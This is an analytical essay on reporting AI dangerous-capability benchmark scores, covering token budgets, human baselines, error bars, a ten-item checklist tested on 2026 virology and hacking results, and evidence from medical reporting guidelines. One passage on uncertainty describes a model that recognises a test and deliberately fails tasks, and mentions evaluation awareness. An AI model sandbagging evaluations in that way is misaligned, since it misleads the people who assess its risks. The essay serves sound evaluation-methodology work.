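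The Decoder reported, in its account of AISI's work, that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. The budget can therefore affect which model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, the older model gains three points each time the budget doubles, and the newer one gains six.

| Tokens per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 44% |
| 4 million | 56% | 56% |
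| 16 million | 62% | 68% |
| 64 million | 68% | 80% |

A developer who tested both models only at 1 million tokens would conclude that the newer one was worse at hacking. If one company tested the older model at 64 million tokens and another tested the newer one at 4 million, the older model would appear better, scoring 68% to the newer one's 56%. With both curves, readers could compare the models at any token budget that both curves cover. They could also see whether a score was still rising when the tester stopped, in which case someone who used more tokens would probably get a higher score.

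Evaluators can plot success rates across a range of token budgets by running one set of attempts at the largest budget. AISI plots the cumulative success rate against the tokens used, so a task that an agent solves after 3 million tokens counts as solved at every larger budget. This method is less reliable if the model is told its limit, because it may work differently with a limit of 64 million tokens than with a limit of 1 million.

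Low token limits reduce scores most on long tasks. The Decoder reports that, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI, agents need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. A tight limit therefore has much the same effect as dropping the longest tasks from the test. AISI sensibly includes its limit of 2.5 million tokens in the caption to its chart of the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, so anyone who copies the chart is likely to copy the limit too.

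Developers also express budgets in time, steps, money or reasoning effort, and these units don't convert reliably into one another. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning effort as with the maximum, and it scored lower at low effort than at none. The effort setting can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a general index of model ability at its "max" setting but ties with its rivals one setting lower, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

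Money is the natural measure of what an attacker could afford, but prices change. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task, so one attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs as much as six with Sol. A report that gives only the cost of a run should at least state the date of the prices used.

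How much work a system can do within a time limit depends on hardware and software as well as the model. Frieder's system includes a small helper model that speeds up text generation, so the system can do more work on each puzzle within a nine-hour limit. A step limit is no better, since one step may be a single command and another a long program.

Tokens are probably the best main unit, but a report has to specify which ones count. An agent that rereads its whole conversation at every step can consume millions of tokens while writing very few. The entry should read:

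> Each attempt was limited to [number] tokens, counting [input, cached input, output], and to [time], [steps] and [cost, at prices on this date]. Reasoning effort was set to [setting]. The model [was or was not] told its limits. Of the failed attempts, [number for each limit] reached a limit. The model scored [scores] at budgets of [two or more budgets].

The number of failed attempts that reached a budget limit is easy to record and helps readers interpret the score. If a model fails 40 of 100 attempts and none of the 40 ran out of budget, a larger budget would probably change little. If 30 of the 40 ran out, the model might have done much better with more.

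Budget curves may matter less for biology questions than for hacking. Extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a written virology question can't check its answer by running an experiment. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within the standard budget. But a budget can also be too small for biology questions: ChatGPT agent's biology scores fell when it began answering after a single short reasoning step. Developers who find a full curve excessive could report the scores at the full budget and at half of it, so readers can see what the last doubling added.

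## Baselines and uncertainty

A reader can learn little from a score of 60% without knowing how well people do on the same tasks and how much the score could have changed by chance. The list therefore includes the baseline (item 9) and the uncertainty (item 10).

### Who the people were

Some model reports claim that a model scored "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues take this complaint, and much of their advice on human baselines, from 2025 work by Wei and colleagues. An average from five graduate students is a much lower bar than an average from 36 working virologists, but both could appear in a chart as "expert".

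*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its baseline unusually well. The benchmark gives AI agents three biology tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, getting fragments past DNA order screening, and programming a laboratory robot.

| What to state | The expert baseline in ABC-Bench |
|---|---|
| Who the people were | Biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python |
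| How many | 12, 13 and 9 for the three tasks |
| How the testers checked them | CV checks, and screenshots during the work through Upwork, a freelancing site |
| Pay | $200 per finished task, on condition of reasonable effort |
| Time | At most five hours per task |
| Tools | No help from AI |
| Differences from the model's test | The testers fixed simple syntax errors in the experts' code before scoring it |

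Reports seem to rarely give details such as time limits for their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of the 49 gave a time limit. None of the benchmarks were dangerous-capability tests.

Pay, time and tools matter because a model looks more dangerous than it is when the experts it is compared with perform below their ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that their experts could have done better. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, but the test required a Python script, and several experts made coding errors. Liu and colleagues also think that some experts would have spent more time checking their later work if they had received feedback on the early tasks.

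The time limit also affects what the comparison can show. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They answered in the same format as the models, which makes the scores easier to compare. But a model that beats experts under this limit might not beat experts who have a week, as an attacker may well have.

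People and models often answer different sets of questions. Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's test on human pathogens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* compares this with a human expert baseline of 31%. The experts answered only questions chosen for their own fields, while Beam answered the full set. They would probably have done worse outside their fields, so the comparison may favor the experts, but their questions may also have been harder than average. It would be fairer to score the model on each expert's set of questions and average the results.

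### Above and below "expert"

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 0.75 on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, more than twice the expert average of 0.33. But Liu and colleagues place it at only the 58th percentile of the same experts, which means that five of the twelve did at least as well.

The published mean, standard error and percentiles all fit a simple pattern, in which seven experts scored zero, four scored 0.75 and one scored 1.00. If that is right, the same twelve people provide at least four baselines:

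| Baseline | Expert score | Kimi K2.5, at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0 | Above |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.33 | Above |
| Mean of the five who scored above zero | 0.80 | Below |
| Best expert | 1.00 | Below |

The right human baseline depends on the threat. Someone who wants to know how rare the skill is among biologists needs the whole distribution of scores. Someone worried about an attacker who can hire a specialist should look at the experts who could do the task, although selecting people by their results slightly overstates their ability. Percentiles alone can also mislead. Qwen3.5, another open-weight model, scored 0.76, only 0.01 more than Kimi, and ranked at the 92nd percentile. The safest option is to publish each person's score without names.

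Twelve people is also a small sample. The standard error of their mean was 0.12, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 70 experts. At $200 each, their fees would total $14,000, less than the cost of ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra, though finding that many qualified people may be harder than paying them.

The entry for the baseline should read:

> The human score was [score and uncertainty], the [mean, median or other statistic] of [number] people with [qualifications]. We recruited them through [channel] and paid them [amount and any bonus]. They had [time limit], typically spent [time] and could use [tools]. Their tasks, answer format and scoring rule [matched the model's, or differed in these ways]. [Table or file] lists each person's score.

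### When no human comparison is possible

McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons for omitting a human baseline to fall into two groups. The comparison may be infeasible because it is too expensive, illegal or dangerous, as when a task involves making a prohibited substance. It may also be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models already score far above experts. The developer should give evidence for the reason, such as a cost estimate.

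The report then needs some other comparison. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can show that a stronger model scores higher on the same test. This takes little work, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that small increases can add up across releases. If each new model scores four points higher than the last and its developer calls it "similar to existing models", the score will have risen 20 points after five releases without anyone flagging the increase.

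A panel of specialists can instead agree on a score that would be worrying. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe eight biosecurity experts who settle on 45–65% as moderately concerning and anything higher as highly concerning. The report should specify whether the panel chose its thresholds before seeing the model's score. The alternative entry is:

> We have no human score because [reason and evidence]. We compare the model with [named model or threshold]. [Who] chose this comparison by [method] [before or after] the run.

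### Variation between tasks and between runs

Suppose a model passes 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%. In a second run it might pass 22 or 27, because it generates new answers each time. Its score would also change on 40 other tasks of the same kind, since some would suit it better than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation between tasks data noise. They combine as follows:

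variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of attempts at each. *B* is the variance of the model's true success rate across tasks, and *W* is the variance of a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks. The square root of the result is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

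Running more attempts per task (*K*) reduces only the *W*/*K* part of the variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the variance between tasks (*B*) 1/12 and the average variance within tasks (*W*) 1/6. With 40 such tasks, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points with one attempt per task and 5.6 with four, and it cannot fall below 4.6 however many attempts are run.

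Two mistakes make a score look more certain than it is. One is to treat ten attempts at each of 40 tasks as 400 independent results, which in Miller's example gives a standard error of 2.5 points, half the correct figure. The other is to report only how much the score varied between complete runs, which leaves out *B*. STREAM's criterion on uncertainty doesn't require developers to specify which kind of variation their measure covers.

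With one attempt per task, *B* + *W* equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. The standard error is then:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A model that scores 60% on 40 tasks has a standard error of 7.7 points. A second model that scores 70% on the same number of tasks has a standard error of 7.2 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(7.7² + 7.2²), or 10.6 points. The second model is ahead by 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +31, so it could easily be the worse of the two. With the same scores, the interval would exclude zero only if the test had at least 173 tasks.

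An uncertainty interval belongs on the minimum list because it shows whether a different sample of tasks or another run could plausibly reverse the order of the scores. A strict reading of the rule for the list would exclude it, since an interval doesn't change any score.

The simple formula also understates uncertainty on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of test results with known true scores. On tests with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it even less often. When a model passes every challenge, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail a similar challenge.

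Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a slightly more complicated formula that standard software includes. For 35 passes out of 35, the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 100%. For 24 out of 40, it runs from 45% to 74%, almost the same as the simple formula's 45% to 75%. The choice of formula therefore matters most when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%.

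### Related tasks

The simple formula assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain several tasks about the same program, virus or laboratory protocol. A model that understands the program will tend to pass all of its tasks, so five tasks about one program provide less information than five tasks about different ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the simple standard error:

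clustered standard error = √(SE² + *S*/*n*²)

*S* is the sum, over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group, of the product of the two tasks' deviations from the average score. If tasks in a group tend to pass or fail together, *S* is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model.

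A shortcut for handling grouped tasks is to multiply the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of tasks per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 40 tasks consist of eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3. The multiplier is then 1.48, which means the 40 tasks give about as much precision as 18 independent ones. The interval for the 10-point difference widens to between −21 and +41 points.

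The effect can be smaller. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. It found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu also found that when a test has very few groups, its uncertainty can't be estimated from its own results. The cluster bootstrap, a common method, estimates error by repeatedly redrawing whole groups from the test. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one, because every redraw gave the same repository. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier models' results, which worked well for average success rates but less well for success within 16 attempts.

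All 41 flaws in the hacking test ExploitBench are in one JavaScript engine, so no analysis of the results can show how much a model's success would vary from one program to another. Reports should therefore give the number of groups of related tasks beside the number of tasks, as Miller suggests.

### Two models on the same tasks

The interval from −11 to +31 ignores the fact that both models took the same test. If both find the same tasks hard, much of the variation between tasks cancels out when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each task. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*n*. Its size depends on how often the models disagree, which two percentages can't reveal. All three rows in this table are consistent with 60% for model A and 70% for model B:

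| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 12 | +1 to +19 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 | −7 to +27 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 2 | −14 to +34 |

If B passes everything that A passes and four more tasks, B's lead looks real, but the same lead could be due to chance if each model passes many tasks that the other fails. Even the first case calls for some caution because it depends on only four tasks. If each model were equally likely to win a task on which they disagree, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight. Bowyer and colleagues also found that ordinary paired confidence intervals are too narrow on small tests.

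Per-task results are even more useful when models attempt each task repeatedly. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if a reader has only their overall scores. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

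Without per-task results, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the simple standard error of one model's score. For the 40-task example, this gives an interval from about −5 to +25. The rule gives only a typical value, and a particular pair of models may be much more or less alike.

Publishing per-task results takes almost no extra work, since the harness has already recorded them. Each task needs a fixed label so that readers can match results from two developers, but the label can be an arbitrary number.

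### These tasks or tasks of this kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind.

Suppose model A always passes the same 24 of 40 tasks and model B always passes the same 28. Their benchmark accuracies are exactly 60% and 70%. B is certainly better on these tasks, but A might do better on another 40 of the same kind. Suppose a third model has a 60% chance of passing each task. One run gives its benchmark accuracy with a standard error of 7.7 points. Ten runs reduce the standard error to 2.4 points, both for accuracy on these tasks and for accuracy on others of the same kind, because no task is harder for this model than any other.

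The two kinds of accuracy therefore need different intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, the simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a developer with at least two attempts per task, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is:

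(1/*n*) √(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*K* − 1))

where *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts that passed task *i*. Benchmark accuracy is enough to show which model did better on a fixed test. A conclusion about risk usually requires generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues also propose a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that:

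log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the answers. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions.

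A score can vary because some questions are harder than others or because models answer the same question differently on each attempt. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. The models were fairly consistent on each question about tables of data, but did much better on some of these questions than others. Questions about logical fallacies differed less from one another, though the models were less consistent on each one. Extra attempts at each question would therefore improve the precision of the fallacies score more than that of the tables score.

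The estimated difficulties can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, they correlated only weakly with the question writers' difficulty labels. A developer with a private weapons test and results from two or three models would have much less data for these estimates, so the simpler formulas may be the realistic minimum.

### What the interval leaves out

These intervals measure only chance variation, so they don't correct a test that is wrong in the same direction every time. Adding tasks to such a test makes readers more confident in the wrong score, because the interval narrows while the error remains. For example, if weak elicitation lowers a model's score from 75% to 60%, a 40-task test gives an interval from about 45% to 75%, which just includes the correct score. A 4,000-task test gives an interval from 58.5% to 61.5%, which is far below it.

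Leaked answers raise a model's score. Suppose 8 of the 40 tasks were in the model's training data, and it passed all 8 but would otherwise have passed only 4. Its score is then 10 points too high, and it will probably be too high on every run. One remedy is to test on blind data, meaning questions that developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme of independent tests on such data.

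A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. If it could pass 28 of the 40 tasks but deliberately fails eight of those, it scores 50%, with an interval from about 35% to 65% that excludes its true ability of 70%. Repeated runs won't help if it fails the same eight each time, because a model that couldn't do those tasks would produce the same results. In September, OpenAI added a related warning to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, saying that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

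No formula can add these errors to the interval, so the entry for uncertainty needs room for them in words:

> The score was [score] on [number] tasks in [number] related groups, with [number] attempts per task. The 95% interval is [range] for these tasks and [range] for tasks of this kind, calculated by [method]. On the same tasks, the model scored [number] points higher than [other model], with a paired 95% interval of [range]. [Table or file] lists the results for each task under a fixed label. The intervals do not account for error from weak elicitation, leaked answers or the model recognizing the test. We checked for these by [methods] and found [results].

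## The full list applied to two published results

No company, government or standards body has adopted the ten items below as a list. They combine parts of STREAM, the International Network's guidance, TRIPOD-LLM and CONSORT. The question of how refusals count in the score does not come from any of these sources.

| | Item | Question | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark and version | Which release did the testers run, and what did they change? | A version number, date or hash, and a list of changes |
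| 2 | Task subset | How many of the tasks count towards the score? | Two numbers, and which tasks the testers dropped, when and why |
| 3 | Scoring rule and grader | What exactly is a pass, and who or what decides? | The pass condition, the grader and the errors found in a check |
| 4 | Model variant | Which version took the test, with which safeguards, and how did refusals count? | The version and date, the safeguards, the number of refusals and the scoring rule for them |
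| 5 | Harness | What software and machines ran the test? | A version or code commit, the hardware and the number of faulty runs |
| 6 | Scaffold | What tools, memory and instructions did the model have? | A list, and whether anyone tuned them on the test's own tasks |
| 7 | Attempts | How many tries did each task get, and how do they combine into a score? | A number and a rule |
| 8 | Budget | When did an attempt have to stop? | The limits, and how many failed attempts reached them |
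| 9 | Baseline | Who or what is the model's score compared with? | The number of people, their qualifications and conditions, or the reason for having none |
| 10 | Uncertainty | How much could the score change by chance? | A 95% interval, its method and the results for each task |

A good answer is specific enough for a second reader to check. "We used standard settings" does not answer any of the ten questions.

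An item is stated if the model report answers the whole question, partly stated if the report answers only some of it or gives conflicting answers, and absent if the report doesn't answer it anywhere, including the appendices. Each grade should come with a page or section number. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a precedent, since it grades developers' reports item by item and gives page references.

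The grader should also note the report's date, because companies revise their reports. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and changed it on three later dates that month. One change corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after OpenAI found a misconfiguration.

### Three verdicts

Each grade describes a single report, but readers want to know whether two reports' scores can be compared. The verdict for each pair is directly comparable, comparable after a stated adjustment, or not comparable.

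Two scores are directly comparable if the answers to all ten questions match, or differ too little to change which model is ahead. This is easiest to achieve when one team tests all the models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports results for those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. A single team can still vary the set-up between models, but it knows when it has done so.

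Scores on hacking tests often need adjusting before they can be compared. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks and reported 83.1%, while the paper that introduced the test used 300 of them. Tech Jacks Solutions, which charted the scores, warns readers not to compare scores from the two sets of tasks directly, which is sound advice for anyone who has only the totals. If Anthropic published its result for each task, readers could recalculate Mythos's score on the same 300, which would remove that difference. If the 300 were chosen at random, even the totals would be useful, with a margin of about four points either way for a model that passes 83% of tasks.

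Readers can sometimes work out which model is ahead without knowing the exact adjusted scores. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, the security vendor Penligent lists 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 73.5% for GPT-5.6. In their September reports on newer models, OpenAI combined the flags from five attempts and Anthropic combined those from three. If the companies used the same rules for these older models, GPT-5.6 had two more attempts than Mythos 5 and still scored lower. Removing those attempts could widen Mythos 5's lead but not narrow it, so Mythos 5 would still rank first.

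Two scores are not comparable when a difference in how they were obtained could reverse their order and nobody outside the company can correct for it. OpenAI's own results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, seem to have this problem. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI adapted for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives 32.1% for the model's successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Yet according to Penligent, OpenAI reports that the successor did better on this test.

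These statements are consistent only if something about the test changed between the two scores. The change may have been the "v1" release of ExploitGym, which keeps the test environment offline. It may also have been a switch between the two settings that *ExploitGym*, the paper behind the test, describes for each task, one with standard software defences on and one with them off. A reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that OpenAI's security model had got worse.

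### Two virology scores from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies' model reports include results from SecureBio's virology test. Mythos scored 0.58, or 58%, and Astra scored 55.78%, so Mythos appears to lead by about two points.

Both companies released newer models in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September scores are a good test of the list because they are so close that one item can determine which model is ahead.

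The answers can be less exact when the gap is larger. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the best published rival on 18 measures, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran Mythos on its own harness, and the rivals' scores came from their own developers. Mythos led on 17 measures, by a median of 13.1 points. A change of set-up could erase a two-point lead much more easily than a lead of that size. Some of Mythos's leads would probably survive such a change, but perhaps not all, since a different scaffold raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points.

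A reader doesn't need all ten answers to rule out a direct comparison, because one unsettled item is enough if it could reverse the order. For the virology scores, four answers bear most directly on the verdict:

| Item | Report | What the developer states | Place | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | Anthropic | An updated version of the test, with two older models' scores on both versions | Virology results | At least partly stated |
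| 2. Task subset | OpenAI | 322 questions, which is the size SecureBio gives for the whole test | Virology results | Stated |
| 4. Refusals | OpenAI | 55.78% with refusals as failures, 63.11% with refusals as successes | Virology results | Stated |
| 4. Version of the model | Anthropic | The final version for every risk evaluation, but an earlier helpful-only version for several tests prone to refusals | Summary of the risk evaluations, and a few pages later | Partly stated |

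The two scores are not comparable as published because of the conflict in the last row. If the 58% came from the final version of Mythos, refusals may have lowered it, as they lowered Astra's 55.78%, and Mythos leads. If it came from the helpful-only version, refusals probably had little effect, so it is fairer to compare it with Astra's score excluding refusals, about 60.2%, which puts Astra ahead.

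The version of the test also makes the two results hard to compare. Anthropic's update raised one older model's score and lowered another's, each by three or four points. If the update caused those changes, scores on Anthropic's version may not be comparable with scores on OpenAI's. If the changes were due to chance, chance could easily explain the two-point gap between Mythos and Astra too. Either way, the gap doesn't support the claim that Mythos knows more virology.

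If each model answered 322 questions once and we treat the results as independent, a rough 95% interval for Mythos's lead is −5 to +10 points. Wang's rule of thumb for two models that took the same questions gives a narrower interval of −3 to +8. Both intervals include zero, so Mythos's lead could be due to chance even if the scores are fully comparable.

### Two sentences that would repair the comparison

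The unclear model version does the most damage, and Anthropic could repair it with two sentences:

> The score of 0.58 comes from [the final version, or the earlier helpful-only version]. The model refused [number] of [number] questions, and we [counted these as failures, or left them out].

Other testers already publish statements this short. AISI explains in one sentence that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show how the public versions would perform. METR (2026) gives the date of its observations and the kind of access it had in a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. It adds that a later assessment refers to the same snapshot as "Model 3 Early", so readers can connect the two documents.

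Readers have drawn the wrong conclusion from this kind of gap before. In the spring of 2026, some people judged that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that they were judging an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that the comparison changed once UK AISI tested the April version. Many of the tests were also close to saturation, which contributed to the mistake.

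Safeguards alone can change a score by more than the virology gap. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, but their scores differ by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) attributes this difference to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

Suppose, then, that Anthropic had added the two sentences and that the other nine items matched. The verdict would depend on what the sentences said:

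| Source of Mythos's 58% | Matching score for Astra | Model ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version, refusals counted as failures | 55.78% | Mythos, by about 2 points | Directly comparable |
| Final version, refusals left out | About 60.2% | Astra, by about 2 points | Comparable after adjusting Astra's score |
| Helpful-only version that refused nothing | About 60.2% | Astra, by about 2 points | Roughly comparable after the same adjustment |

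The last comparison is only rough, because a helpful-only version can differ from the final one in ability as well as in refusals.

The second sentence of the repair is as important as the first because, even in the first row, a reader who wants to compare knowledge alone would need the number of questions that Mythos refused. If it refused about 12 of 322, its score with refusals left out would be about 60.2%, the same as Astra's. Astra would be ahead on the questions each model answered if Mythos refused fewer than that, and behind if it refused more.

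### Why a total would mislead

A mark out of ten for each report would be a poor guide to whether two test scores are comparable, though it would be easy to publish and a low mark might embarrass a developer into doing better.

Omitting one item from a report can leave readers unable to tell which of two models did better. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% on the original test but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which OpenAI reports separately. A rival developer might report 70% on "ExploitBench" and state nine of the ten items on the list, leaving out only the version. Its model would be 30 points behind Astra if the score came from the original test and 31 points ahead if it came from the rebuilt one, and the other nine items wouldn't help the reader determine which test was used.

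If the rival did state the version, but had run the rebuilt test while a third company ran the original, both reports would earn ten out of ten and their test scores still couldn't be compared. The checklist total counts how many questions each developer answered. It doesn't show whether they gave the same answers, which a comparison depends on.

Conversely, two reports might both leave out the human baseline, the hardware and the check on the grader, and each score seven out of ten. If one model passes 80% of the tasks and the other 20%, with everything else the same, those omissions are unlikely to account for the gap. The missing baseline could not affect the gap at all, though a reader would need it to know whether either model outperforms experts.

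Weighting the items by importance wouldn't solve the problem, because an item's importance varies from one pair of scores to the next. The model variant matters most for the two virology scores, but the budget may matter most on ExploitBench. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol beats another OpenAI model on that test under the standard limit of 300 turns, but its lead shrinks when both have 600.

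A total score also rewards the wrong effort, because a developer who wants a better mark will start with easy items, such as the benchmark's name, rather than full details of elicitation, which no report in the 2025 audit gave.

Totals are still reasonable for tracking how complete one company's reports are from year to year, as long as the list stays the same. For a pair of scores, it is more useful to publish whether they can be compared and, if not, which item prevents it. For Mythos 5.1 and Astra on the virology test, that would be "not comparable, because Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which version of Mythos took the test".

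## Whether checklists make reports more complete

The case for a mandatory list depends on whether a checklist gets people to report details they would otherwise leave out. Medical journals have used checklists for 30 years, and researchers have run randomised trials of several ways to use them. Asking authors to fill in a checklist has usually changed little. The most promising results come from journals where someone compared the checklist with the paper and asked the authors for what was missing.

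### Journals that endorse CONSORT

A journal can endorse CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, by publishing a supportive editorial, mentioning it in the instructions to authors, or requiring a completed checklist. In a review for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues examined whether endorsement makes reports more complete. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012) summarises the review, which found 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review's 27 outcomes were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding (who was kept from knowing which treatment each patient received) and a total score.

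Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes, but only five of the differences were statistically significant, including the difference in total score. The table shows the other four, and the two items on which endorsing journals did no better. The risk ratio is the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported an item adequately, divided by the share in other journals.

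| Item | Risk ratio | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers hid upcoming assignments from the people enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they decided on the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Description of the treatment | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Which patients could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

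The description of the treatment may not have improved because most trials in both groups already described it adequately. The confidence interval suggests this, since it is very narrow for an estimate based on only 638 trials. An AI checklist would probably show the same pattern. Developers already name the benchmark, so a checklist can't improve that item much, but it could do more for neglected items such as the budget.

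A large ratio can still leave most reports incomplete. Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, give the percentages behind the 1.81. Only 45% of trials in endorsing journals adequately described how researchers hid upcoming assignments, compared with 22% elsewhere. (Dividing one by the other gives about 2 because the review weighted its 16 evaluations rather than simply adding up their trials.)

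None of the evaluations was randomised, so something other than endorsement may explain the more complete reporting. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also attract more careful authors, employ better editors or reject more poor papers. Reporting may also have been improving at all journals. Three of the review's five authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT, and a fourth worked on it as research staff. They nevertheless conclude cautiously that endorsement "may benefit" completeness and that reporting remains poor.

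The review also couldn't establish what endorsing journals did to enforce the guideline. Many seem to have done very little. Shamseer and colleagues read the instructions to authors of 168 leading medical journals in 2014. Of these, 106 (63%) mentioned CONSORT, up from 22% of a similar sample in 2003. But only 44 told authors they must use it, and 38 required a completed checklist. The Cochrane result therefore mostly reflects weak policies, and a strict policy might improve reporting more.

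CONSORT also has better evidence behind it than most guidelines. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, a review of nine other guidelines could not determine whether journal endorsement was linked to more complete reports. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found that reporting of animal research was no better in journals that supported the ARRIVE guidelines, the field's counterpart to CONSORT.

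### What happened in randomised trials

Randomised trials assign manuscripts to the checklist at random, so careful authors choosing journals with stricter standards can't skew the results. Four teams ran such trials, using checklists in quite different ways.

In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested an online tool at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not ask for a completed checklist. Editors asked authors to use the tool while revising their papers. Some authors received a checklist tailored to their type of trial and were told to submit it with the revised paper. The others received only a program for drawing the participant flow diagram.

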